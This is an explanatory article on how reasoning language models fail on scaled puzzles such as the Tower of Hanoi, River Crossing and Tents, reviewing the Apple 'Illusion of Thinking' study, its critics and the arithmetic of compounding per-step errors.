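# Where reasoning models fail: less effort on harder problems, errors in following a given algorithm, missed omissions and unrevised hypotheses

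## What is a reasoning model, and how can its failures be measured?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Examples include DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3-mini and the thinking mode of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all from early 2025, and OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra. Since 2025, researchers have reported four weaknesses in these models. The everyday examples below are invented.

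- Some models write less working once a problem passes a certain difficulty, although they have plenty of room left: a request for a rota for 8 nurses gets pages of working, and the same request for 40 nurses gets half a page and a rota that breaks the rules.
- Models make mistakes when they carry out a long procedure that the user has spelled out for them: the payroll rule stands in the prompt, and the pay of employee 140 still comes out wrong.
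- Models overlook information that is absent: a user asks what the new draft of a contract drops from the old one, and the reply lists three small cuts but not the termination clause.
- Models often keep a hypothesis that the evidence contradicts: the first diagnosis for a dead laptop is the battery, the user reports that a new battery changed nothing, and the next three suggestions are still about the battery.

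### What the strongest models can do

Reasoning models can fail in these ways and still be capable of difficult work. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the prime numbers, which he had worked out with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every deduction, and independent mathematicians confirmed the steps with several checkers the next day (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Alpöge steered the search for about six weeks (Techno-Science, *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*), and the Clay Mathematics Institute will require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance before it considers awarding its million-dollar prize. OpenAI reports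 that its model GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems (*GPT-6 Astra*), and, for software work, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 74.1% on DeepSWE v1.1 (InfoQ, 2026). OpenAI also reports that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scores 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

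A model with these weaknesses can still produce a sound proof, even after many errors along the way, because the proof checker Lean rejects any deduction that does not follow. Most work has no such checker. *Understanding AI* also raises the possibility that this kind of skill is limited to abstract fields like mathematics and coding, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding.

Many of the experiments on the four weaknesses used models from early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. Researchers have to repeat the tests on a newer model to find out whether it shares a weakness measured in an older one.

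### Tokens, traces, budgets and effort

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. For example, "unbelievable" might be split into "un", "believ" and "able". The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

Because a model's output is sampled at random, it can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Researchers therefore ask each question many times. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a set of puzzle experiments at Apple, used 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. That is enough to tell a 90% success rate from a 10% one, but too few for fine distinctions, since a model with a true success rate of 50% will quite often score 40% or 60% on 25 attempts.

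A model spends a roughly fixed amount of computation on each token, so writing out its steps before answering gives it more computation to reach the answer. It also puts intermediate results into the text, where later steps can use them. The tokens in these steps are called thinking tokens (OpenAI calls them reasoning tokens), and together they form the reasoning trace. Much of a trace looks like rough notes. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of one model's traces, reports that phrases such as "wait" or "alternatively" often mark places where the model reconsiders what it has written.

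DeepSeek-R1 shows its trace, but according to OpenAI's developer guide, the company hides its models' traces, bills customers for the thinking tokens and reports only their number. Researchers can therefore count the thinking tokens of nearly any model but can read the traces of only some. Even a readable trace should be interpreted with care. Shojaee and colleagues cite earlier work in which the trace and the final answer did not match.

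Three quantities are easy to confuse:

- The token budget is the most tokens that a model may write in one response, working and answer together. If the model hits the limit, the response breaks off, sometimes before any visible answer. OpenAI advises developers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens when they start out.
- The effort setting is a control with which the user asks for more or less working. OpenAI's runs from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" up to "max", though GPT-6.2 Astra refuses "none". The company suggests "xhigh", one step below the top, for agent tasks that require long runs.
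- Reasoning effort is what the model actually spends, in thinking tokens. OpenAI gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands, depending on the problem.

For example, a model might have a limit of 64,000 tokens, run at "high" effort, and use only 9,000. If it gets the answer wrong, it did not run out of tokens. Experiments on effort need to distinguish this kind of failure from one where the model reaches its limit, because the two have different causes. OpenAI's guide also describes its models as adaptive at every setting, using fewer tokens for simple tasks and more for complex ones. The first weakness is a departure from this desirable behavior, since reasoning models can put less effort into harder problems.

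### How training produces long working

A model can learn to write at length without being taught to. The clearest public account of this is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes an experimental model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The company made it by further training an ordinary language model with reinforcement learning, a method that makes behaviour more likely when it earns a reward and less likely when it does not.

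Training rewarded the model for a correct final answer and for the right format. A program checked the answer by comparing it with the known solution to a mathematics problem or by running code against test cases. The format required the model to put its working between one pair of markers and its answer between another. Neither reward depended on the content of the working.

For each question, the model produced 16 attempts. The training method scored each attempt by taking its reward, subtracting the average reward of the 16 and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose that all 16 attempts follow the format and 4 are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely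 and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts are correct, or all are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

Over 10,400 training steps, the responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model began to check its results and try alternative routes, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its working. Training probably reinforced this behavior because attempts that went back over their own steps were right more often. Accuracy and response length both jumped when DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200.

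DeepSeek-R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek first trained on several thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning and added a reward for staying in one language. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) lists a further round of reinforcement learning towards human preferences.

Under this recipe, a trace with a faulty step still receives the full accuracy reward if the final answer is right. The accuracy reward also needs questions with known answers, so this part of the training consists of complete, solvable problems, which users don't always supply.

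### Why researchers use puzzles

The usual way to test a model is with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. But the questions and answers tend to end up on the web, where companies get text to train their models. Researchers call this contamination, and it means a model may do well because it has already seen the answers.

Shojaee and colleagues give an example. Human contestants did better on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 AIME, which suggests that the 2025 problems were, if anything, easier, but the models did worse on them. One explanation is that the training data included the 2024 problems but mostly not the 2025 ones. The scores are not conclusive evidence of this, and a competition can't settle the question because nobody can make an AIME problem slightly harder without changing anything else about it.

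An experimenter can easily make a puzzle larger by adding a disk or a block while keeping the rules and wording the same. If accuracy falls as the puzzle grows, the cause cannot be missing background knowledge or an odd phrase in the question.

A program can also check every move. Shojaee and colleagues' simulator tests each move against the rules and records the first illegal one, which shows how far a solution got before it went wrong. Their main accuracy score counts a solution as correct only if every move is legal and the puzzle ends in the goal position, though the solution need not be the shortest. A solution whose first illegal move is move 900 therefore scores zero, as does one that fails at move 1.

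Finally, a program can generate new instances. In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) built a test that creates its problems at random when it runs, from more than 10^15 possible instances per task. They put the chance that a given instance is already in a training corpus below one in a thousand. This claim covers only exact instances. A model may well have learned the general method, which they regard as legitimate.

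This last advantage is small for the best-known puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi. The standard version has only one instance for each number of disks, and its solution is a common exercise in programming courses. *BeyondBench* creates more instances by using random starting positions and different names for the pegs. Shojaee and colleagues accept that solution programs for their puzzles are probably in the training data. A model's success on the standard Tower of Hanoi could therefore be recall. Its failures are more informative because unfamiliarity with the puzzle is unlikely to explain them.

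### The Tower of Hanoi

The puzzle has three pegs and N disks of different sizes. The disks start on the left peg, stacked in order of size with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the right peg under three rules: only one disk can be moved at a time, only the top disk on a peg can be taken, and a larger disk can never be placed on a smaller one.

The standard solution is recursive, which means that it solves the puzzle by way of a smaller copy of the same puzzle. To move N disks from left to right:

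1. Move the top N − 1 disks from the left peg to the middle peg, by this same method.
2. Move the largest disk from the left peg to the right peg.
3. Move the N − 1 disks from the middle peg to the right peg, again by this method.

Each round deals with one fewer disk, until a single disk remains and the player moves it. For three disks, numbered from 1 (smallest) to 3 (largest), the method takes seven moves. The table lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top.

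| Move | Disk | From | To | Left peg | Middle peg | Right peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 3, 2, 1 | empty | empty |
| 1 | 1 | left | right | 3, 2 | empty | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | left | middle | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | right | middle | 3 | 2, 1 | empty |
| 4 | 3 | left | right | empty | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | middle | left | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | middle | right | 1 | empty | 3, 2 |
| 7 | 1 | left | right | empty | empty | 3, 2, 1 |

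Moves 1 to 3 are the first step of the recipe, move 4 is the second, and moves 5 to 7 are the third.

No solution can be shorter. The largest disk has to move at least once, and it can do so only when all the other disks sit together on a single peg, out of its way. So the player must shift N − 1 disks, move the largest, and shift the N − 1 disks again. If M(N) is the minimum number of moves, then M(N) = 2 × M(N − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, and this works out to M(N) = 2^N − 1. Every extra disk roughly doubles the work. Srivastava and colleagues reckon with about 12 tokens per move, which gives a sense of how long the bare list of moves becomes, without any thinking tokens:

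| Disks (N) | Minimum moves (2^N − 1) | Tokens for the list, at 12 per move |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 84 |
| 5 | 31 | 372 |
| 8 | 255 | 3,060 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 12,276 |

A person can solve the puzzle by hand with an even simpler method. On every odd-numbered move, the player shifts the smallest disk one place along a fixed cycle of pegs (left, right, middle, then left again if N is odd; the reverse order if N is even). On every even-numbered move, the player makes the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk. A player who knows this method never has to search for a move. The same method solves the three-disk and ten-disk puzzles, but ten disks take many more moves, and the player must keep an accurate record of where the disks are. This makes the puzzle a good test of execution, which means carrying out steps that are already decided, but a much poorer test of working out what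 the steps should be.

### What puzzles leave out

Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles cover only a narrow part of reasoning and may not represent problems that require knowledge of the world. People can also rarely check each step perfectly in ordinary work, such as writing a legal memo, because there is no simulator to check it against.

The number of moves is not a general measure of difficulty. How hard a puzzle is for a model seems to depend partly on how often similar puzzles appeared in its training data, which is why Shojaee and colleagues mostly compare sizes within one puzzle rather than across puzzles. A model that fails at a Hanoi puzzle requiring 255 moves won't necessarily fail at a 255-step office task.

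The Apple experiments gave the models no tools, on the grounds that a program that prints the moves would reveal nothing about the model's own reasoning. That is reasonable for an experiment, but many deployed systems can write and run code, so a test without tools can understate how well they perform. In *BeyondBench*, overall accuracy without tools was 16.81% lower for GPT-5 and 43.95% lower for the much smaller GPT-5-nano.

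A puzzle of this kind includes all the information the solver needs, and all of it is true, so it cannot show whether a model notices a gap in a document or gives up a mistaken hypothesis. To test those abilities, researchers delete known lines from a text, withhold a fact that a question depends on, or supply evidence against a conclusion the model has already reached.

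## Do reasoning models think less when puzzles get harder?

Several reasoning models do, at least on some puzzles. In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models increasingly large versions of the same puzzles and counted the thinking tokens. The counts rose with puzzle size until the puzzles were almost too large for the models to solve. On larger puzzles the counts fell, even though most responses ended well short of the token budget.

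In 2025, three other groups measured how effort changes with puzzle size, one of them a few months before Apple did. They found a similar fall in effort in some models and set-ups but not in others.

### The puzzles and the models

The Tower of Hanoi was one of four puzzles in the Apple study. The other three were:

- Checker Jumping: N red checkers stand at the left end of a row and N blue ones at the right end, with one empty square between them. The player has to swap the two colours. A checker can slide forward into the empty square or jump over one checker of the other colour, and it can never go back. With one checker of each colour, red slides, blue jumps over it, and red slides again.
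- River Crossing: N actors and their N agents have to cross a river. The boat holds two people when there are two or three pairs, and three people when there are more, and it cannot cross empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- Blocks World: lettered blocks stand in two stacks, with room for a third. The player moves one top block at a time until all the blocks form a single stack in a given order. In the four-block version, a stack with B on A and a stack with D on C must become one stack that reads D, B, C, A from the bottom up.

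The puzzles grow at very different rates:

| Puzzle | What N counts | Fewest moves | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | disks | 2^N − 1 | 255 moves for 8 disks |
| Checker Jumping | checkers of each colour | (N + 1)^2 − 1 | 24 moves for 4 of each colour |
| River Crossing | actor–agent pairs | roughly proportional to N | 11 moves for 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | blocks | roughly proportional to N | 7 moves for 4 blocks |

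Critics objected to some of the larger puzzle sizes, and the study's revised version stops at 12 disks for the Tower of Hanoi and five pairs for River Crossing.

To see what thinking adds, Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary language model on which R1 is built. They measured effort in Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller "distilled" model that learned from R1's outputs, and OpenAI's o3-mini at medium and high effort settings. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per response. The researchers left out responses that did not follow the requested format.

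The prompt told the model to write out the complete list of moves whenever it considered a possible solution in its working. A ten-disk list is about 33 times as long as a five-disk list, so the same amount of exploring takes far more tokens on the larger puzzle. Part of the rise in thinking tokens therefore comes from longer lists. The later fall is harder to explain this way, because the complete lists were still getting longer.

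### Where thinking helps

On small puzzles, the models without thinking did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models were ahead, and the gap widened with size. Both kinds of model scored zero on large puzzles, though the reasoning models' accuracy collapsed at a somewhat larger size.

The collapse came at different sizes for different models and puzzles. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was almost always right with five disks, which takes 31 moves. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks and almost none with nine. On River Crossing, most models had collapsed by three pairs.

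Comparing single attempts favours reasoning models because they use many more tokens per attempt. Shojaee and colleagues therefore also compared the models at equal token budgets, using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If an attempt takes 20,000 tokens with thinking and 2,000 without, the model without thinking gets ten attempts for every one the reasoning model gets. The results, averaged over the four puzzles, followed the same pattern. The models without thinking did better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and neither solved the large ones, however many tokens they were allowed.

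The equal-compute comparison is less clear in mathematics. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the models with and without thinking performed about equally well. The reasoning models had a small lead on the 2024 AIME and a larger one on the 2025 AIME. This could mean that thinking helps on harder problems, or it could be another effect of contamination.

Pass@k overstates how useful a model is to someone who can't check its answers. Ten attempts that include one correct solution are useful if a simulator can pick it out, but much less useful to someone who has to choose among ten plausible rotas by eye.

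### How effort changes with size

All the reasoning models showed broadly the same curve. The number of thinking tokens first rose roughly in line with puzzle difficulty, then began to fall near the size at which accuracy collapsed. This effort collapse happened even though the models were far from using up their token budget.

The fall was largest in o3-mini, at both effort settings, and milder in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The pattern held for most combinations of model and puzzle.

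Shojaee and colleagues interpret the fall in token use as a sign of a fundamental limit on how well these models can use extra thinking, but the curve supports a narrower claim. Accuracy was already declining while the models were still using more tokens, so the shorter working on large puzzles cannot have started the decline. It may have made the decline worse, but the researchers did not force a model to continue past the point where it stopped, so the experiment doesn't show whether longer working would have let it solve any of the large puzzles.

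The curve also compares different kinds of attempt, since its averages cover mostly successes on small puzzles and only failures past the collapse. A failed attempt can be short for many reasons, such as the model wrongly concluding that it has solved the puzzle.

### What the traces contain

Shojaee and colleagues analysed the traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A program searched each trace for lists of moves, discarded exact repeats, and ran the remaining lists through the puzzle simulator. For each list, the researchers recorded its position in the trace, whether it was correct and, if not, the first wrong move.

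The results depended on the size of the puzzle:

- On easy puzzles, a correct solution often appeared early, and the model then went on to try out wrong ones. In the Tower of Hanoi with one to four disks, later candidates were no more likely to be correct than earlier ones, and often less likely. Researchers call this overthinking.
- On medium puzzles, the wrong candidates came first and the correct one mostly came late. With five to seven disks, accuracy improved slightly over the course of the trace.
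- On hard puzzles, no candidate was correct. The model often settled on a wrong solution early and never got away from it. This was the case throughout the trace from eight disks upwards.

One published trace illustrates the waste on easy puzzles. Given the Tower of Hanoi with two disks, which takes three moves, Claude wrote down the right answer almost immediately and then went over the same moves six more times. It also suggested that the description of the goal might contain a typo. The program discarded repeats, so it would have counted all of this as a single candidate. The analysis of candidates therefore understates how much of a trace can be redundant.

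Another published trace, from River Crossing with two pairs, shows a more serious problem. Claude rejected several legal positions as violations of the rule about agents, then gave as its solution a sequence that leaves an actor with the other actor's agent. The prompt already contained a correct five-move solution for two pairs, as an example of the answer format. Claude failed because it misapplied the rule, and further searching doesn't help if the final check is unreliable.

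These findings come from a single model whose effort fell relatively little. The same analysis is impossible for o3-mini, whose effort fell the most, because OpenAI hides its reasoning traces. It is unknown whether o3-mini also settled on an early wrong answer or stopped before it had a complete one.

### Errors in unexpected places

Shojaee and colleagues found that the move at which a model makes its first error is much less consistent across puzzle sizes than it should be if the model failed only because long solutions offer more chances for mistakes. In that case, the first error should come at about the same move whatever the size of the puzzle.

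In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. This is odd because the first 1,023 moves of the recursive solution for twelve disks are exactly the ten-disk solution, so the model failed on moves it could make correctly when the puzzle had two fewer disks.

Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models apply a learned strategy inconsistently across puzzle sizes. Chance may also play a part, since with only 25 attempts at each size, the position of the first error could vary considerably.

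Puzzles with longer solutions weren't always harder for the models. Claude was nearly perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but in River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, it typically made an illegal move by about the fourth. River Crossing offers more choices at each step, but finding an 11-move solution still involves a far smaller search than finding the 255-move solution for eight disks. The researchers suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models saw few of them in training. This is a reasonable guess, but they had no access to the training data to check it.

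The reasoning models made their first error later on average than the models without thinking, but the position of that error varied more. On some of the largest puzzles, the models without thinking occasionally got further before their first error.

### The same measurement with tents

In March 2025, three months before the Apple study, *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (Estermann and Wattenhofer) reported a fall in o3-mini's effort. It used the puzzle Tents, in which the player places tents on a grid of squares, some of which contain trees. Each tent must be directly beside its own tree, no two tents may touch, even at a corner, and numbers at the edge give how many tents belong in each row and column. A simple program can solve Tents in time proportional to the number of squares, so the work does not grow exponentially with the size of the puzzle, as it does in the Tower of Hanoi.

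The models tested were o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer Qwen. None solved a grid of more than 100 squares. On the puzzles that o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 solved, the number of tokens they used rose roughly linearly with the number of squares, and R1 used more tokens than o3-mini at every size.

Estermann and Wattenhofer found that, across all of o3-mini's attempts, including failures, the number of reasoning tokens peaked at puzzles of around 100 squares and then declined. The model also stopped finding solutions at that size, so the result agrees well with the curve that Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported for o3-mini. Estermann and Wattenhofer saw no decline in the other models, including DeepSeek-R1, but Shojaee and colleagues did find one in R1. The puzzles and sizes differ too much for these results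 to contradict each other, but R1's collapse in effort may depend on the task.

The Tents experiment also varied o3-mini's effort setting. At the high setting, token use rose more steeply with grid size, and the model solved somewhat larger grids, up to 10 by 10. It also used more tokens on small grids that it could already solve at a lower setting.

### The same measurement with paths

In October, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported a larger test in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*. The prompt lists one-way links between numbered points, and the model has to find a route from one point to another. For example, given the links 2→3, 4→1, 3→6, 5→4 and 5→3, the route from 5 to 6 is 5→3→6.

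The length of the route is a poor measure of difficulty, because even a long route is easy to follow if each point has only one link leading out of it. Rameshkumar and colleagues therefore used a measure called lookahead. It is based on a search that spreads outwards from the start, going one link further in every direction each round. The lookahead is the number of rounds needed to be certain which first step is right. In the example, the first round reaches points 4 and 3, and either could still be correct. The second round reaches 1 and 6, which makes the right first step certain, so the lookahead is 2.

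Some existing tests are easy by this measure. The hard section of NLGraph, an established benchmark, has an average lookahead below about 1.8, and o3-mini found a correct route there 99% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 96%. The new puzzles had lookaheads from 2 to 800 and between 2 and 16 links leading out of the starting point, with ten puzzles for each combination. Accuracy dropped abruptly, typically at a lookahead of 100 to 200 and earlier when there were more starting links, and then went to zero. The larger model o3, which the researchers could afford to run on only a few sizes, scored 10% on the puzzles with two starting links at lookaheads of 300 and 512, and zero on the other sizes it was run on.

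Token counts peaked in the middle of the range and then declined. According to the stop reason recorded for each response, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 rarely hit the length limit. Both findings match Apple's, on a task where the answer's length grows only in proportion to the puzzle's size.

The same rise and fall in output length appeared in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which are not reasoning models, so the training that produces long working may not cause the fall on very large puzzles. However, these two models ran into length limits, which makes their measured lengths less reliable.

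Rameshkumar and colleagues also read 20 of DeepSeek-R1's traces on large puzzles where the model had wrongly reported that no route existed. In 15 of them, R1 had overlooked a link partway along the correct route that was in the prompt. In 5, it had missed one of the links leading out of the starting point. The model then usually searched the remaining routes correctly and reached a dead end. Missing a link early leaves fewer routes to search, so these errors would also shorten the working, and some of the drop in tokens would be a result of them.

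Some failures occurred despite long reasoning. The researchers turned the same puzzles into sentences, such as "If someone is a cat, then they are a mammal", and asked only for the next step in a proof. With two possible steps, guessing is right half the time. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, o3 did about as well as guessing, even though it still wrote many tokens.

### The same puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro

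In July 2025, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on two of Apple's puzzles, ten times at each size. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for the next few moves, updated the position, and asked again, rather than asking for the whole solution at once.

The total number of tokens fell from eight disks upwards, which looks like the Apple result. But an attempt ended at the first mistake, so an early mistake meant fewer requests and a lower total, even if the model used just as many tokens on each request. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues point this out and prefer the average number of tokens per request. They report that this average also rose while the model could solve the puzzle and dropped once it could not.

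The researchers then had two copies of the model take turns. This pair did worse and began to struggle with only four disks, but its token use stayed high on the puzzles it failed. In most attempts, the two copies kept making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal. The researchers interpret high token use as a sign that the model expects to find a solution, and low use as a sign that it does not, but token counts can't establish what the model expects. The comparison does show that the same model can fail the same puzzle after using few tokens or many, depending on how the experimenter sets up the task.

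The River Crossing tests used only puzzles that have a solution. Gemini spent the most tokens on puzzles with four and five actor-agent pairs and a three-person boat, which were also the ones it failed most often. With a four-person boat, it reliably solved the puzzle even for 100 pairs, using few tokens. The larger boat allows a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair rows back, so no actor is separated from their agent. Repeating this for 100 pairs takes close to 200 crossings but almost no thought. A low token count on a large puzzle therefore points to a weakness only if the larger puzzle also takes more thought.

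## Was the collapse caused by the way the puzzles were set?

The way the puzzles were set explains the collapse on some of them. The largest River Crossing puzzles in the first version of the Apple study had no solution, and the full list of moves for the largest Towers of Hanoi exceeded the token budget. But accuracy had already collapsed on smaller puzzles, which had solutions that fit within the budget. A stronger objection to the Apple team's interpretation is that, statistically, accuracy can collapse without any sudden breakdown in reasoning. A model that gets one move in a hundred wrong will solve most five-disk puzzles and almost no ten-disk ones.

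Shojaee and colleagues answered their critics in an appendix to the revised version of their paper, and other researchers re-ran two of the puzzles.

### Did the models run out of room?

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Lawsen argued that models failed large Tower of Hanoi puzzles because the answers were too long to write out. Claude Opus wrote most of the comment, which was widely shared. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Lawsen later described it as a joke filled with errors. Its arguments still need an answer because other critics made some of them seriously.

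Lawsen assumes 10 tokens per move. Listing the 2^N − 1 moves for N disks then takes about 10 × (2^N − 1) tokens, so a budget of L tokens allows roughly log2(L/10) disks. For 64,000 tokens this is 12.6, so a 12-disk list (40,950 tokens) fits but a 13-disk list (81,910 tokens) does not.

The first version of the comment put the limit much lower. It assumed that a model had to write out the whole list of moves so far after each one, so that M moves would take 10 × (1 + 2 + … + M) tokens, or 5 × M × (M + 1). On that assumption, the solution for six disks fits into 64,000 tokens and the solution for seven does not, which is almost exactly where the models began to fail. Readers pointed out that on large puzzles the models go straight to a single final list. Lawsen corrected the assumption, along with a slip in the text that gave 5 tokens per move where the formula used 10, which had not affected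 the result. Lawsen acknowledges that the corrected limit is several disks above the point where accuracy collapsed.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), three researchers at Pfizer, make the same objection in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, using a figure of 8 tokens per move. They calculate that failure is inevitable at around 13 disks, or somewhat earlier because the working also uses tokens. Their claim that this matches the failures in the Apple study is wrong, because DeepSeek-R1 solved almost no puzzles with nine disks.

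Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models went wrong long before they reached their token budget. With eight disks, the first error typically came at around move 40 or 50 of 255 (the appendix gives both figures). With ten disks, it came within roughly the first 100 of 1,023 moves. At 10 tokens per move, an error at move 40 is only 400 tokens into the list. The whole eight-disk list takes about 2,550 tokens, so a model could write it out 25 times within its budget. Shojaee and colleagues nevertheless dropped all puzzles with more than 12 disks.

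In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks for Deterministic Games*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) repeated the one-pass Tower of Hanoi test with up to eight disks on several models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. Accuracy still collapsed, even though no response reached the 30,000-token limit, so running out of tokens does not explain the collapse in this test.

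Lawsen's fallback argument is that models stop early by choice. The evidence is an output posted by a Twitter user, in which a model broke off a Tower of Hanoi solution with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Some failures may well be of this kind, and a scoring program that only checks for a complete list would count them as wrong. But a model that stops early leaves a short list of correct moves, whereas the simulator found wrong moves near the start. Answer length therefore doesn't explain the collapse at seven to nine disks.

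### River Crossings with no solution

Lawsen's other main objection, that some of the puzzles were impossible, is correct. The boat in the Apple study never held more than three people, which is too few to get six or more pairs across. The models scored zero on these puzzles whatever they answered.

According to Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, the puzzle has a solution for any number of pairs if the boat holds four or more people. If the boat holds three, the puzzle can be solved for at most five pairs, and if it holds two, for at most three.

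The limit of five pairs for a three-person boat follows from the rules. When there are agents on both banks, every actor has to be with their own agent, so each bank holds complete pairs. The first trip that brings this about can put at most three agents, and so at most three pairs, on the far bank. Unless the trip is simply undone, a whole pair then has to row back, because anyone rowing back alone would break up a pair. That leaves two pairs on the far bank. The boat can keep taking one pair over and bringing one back, but this makes no progress. The only way to finish is to take all the remaining agents across in a single trip, which works for at most three pairs, or five including the two already across.

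Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with six or more pairs. In their reply they understate the problem, writing that larger puzzles need a boat for four, which changes the puzzle and makes it less suitable as a test of planning. They add that most models had already collapsed at three pairs. This is a fair point, because it means the unsolvable puzzles extended the curve but did not cause the collapse.

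In Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' tests, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the two-person boat, including the three-pair puzzle that had defeated most of the models Apple tested. The researchers suggest that five pairs in a three-person boat is so hard because it lies on a boundary between small puzzles, whose few solutions are easy to find, and larger ones, which have more solutions. The second part can't be true for a three-person boat, because by their own condition the larger puzzles have no solutions. But very few move sequences solve the five-pair puzzle, and that is enough to make it hard.

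Lawsen also claims that the models scored zero for correctly recognising that a puzzle was unsolvable. That claim needs evidence that the models can tell unsolvable puzzles from solvable ones. Khan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the five-pair puzzle without tools, and it failed to solve it. In some runs it confidently declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible", so the same answer to the unsolvable six-pair puzzle would be little evidence that it had recognised the difference.

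A smaller objection concerns Blocks World. Lawsen quotes a prompt that asks for the minimum sequence of moves, although the simulator accepted any valid solution. A program can easily find a short solution, but finding the shortest is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for all large puzzles. A model that took the instruction literally may have been trying to meet a requirement that the simulator didn't check. The appendix doesn't address this objection, though the prompt it prints asks only for "the sequence of moves". The objection could account for some of the Blocks World failures, but it doesn't apply to the other three puzzles.

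### How small errors add up

A solution to the Tower of Hanoi is correct only if every move is. Suppose that a model gets each move right with probability p, that p is the same for every move, that errors are independent, and that the model never goes back to fix one. It then gets two moves right with probability p × p, three with p × p × p, and t moves with

success = p^t.

To find how long a task can be before success falls to a given rate s, set p^t = s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives t × ln(p) = ln(s), so

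horizon length = ln(s) / ln(p).

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to show how much a small change in step accuracy matters. A model with 99% step accuracy has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without error, and one with 99.9% has the same chance of completing about 693. In the Tower of Hanoi, each added disk doubles the number of moves, so this tenfold increase in steps allows only about three more disks.

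| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

In the 99% column, the model is equally accurate on each move whatever the puzzle's size. Its results still look like accuracy collapse, because it solves most of the five-disk puzzles, about a quarter of those with seven disks and essentially none with ten.

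A constant error rate also produces early first errors. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, half of all ten-disk attempts go wrong by move 69, and the first error comes at move 100 on average. Among failed eight-disk attempts, half have gone wrong by about move 62. Shojaee and colleagues report first errors not far from these positions, around move 40 or 50 with eight disks and around move 100 with ten. Early errors are therefore good evidence against the claim that the models ran out of room, but not against the claim that a small chance of error on each move adds up.

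Khan and colleagues object that the Apple study never compared its results with this baseline. For example, a model that gets each step right 99.99% of the time has only a 44% chance of solving a 13-disk puzzle perfectly. They also object that the study reports averages without confidence intervals. That omission matters for the moderate differences between models on medium-sized puzzles, but hardly for a fall from nearly all attempts succeeding to none.

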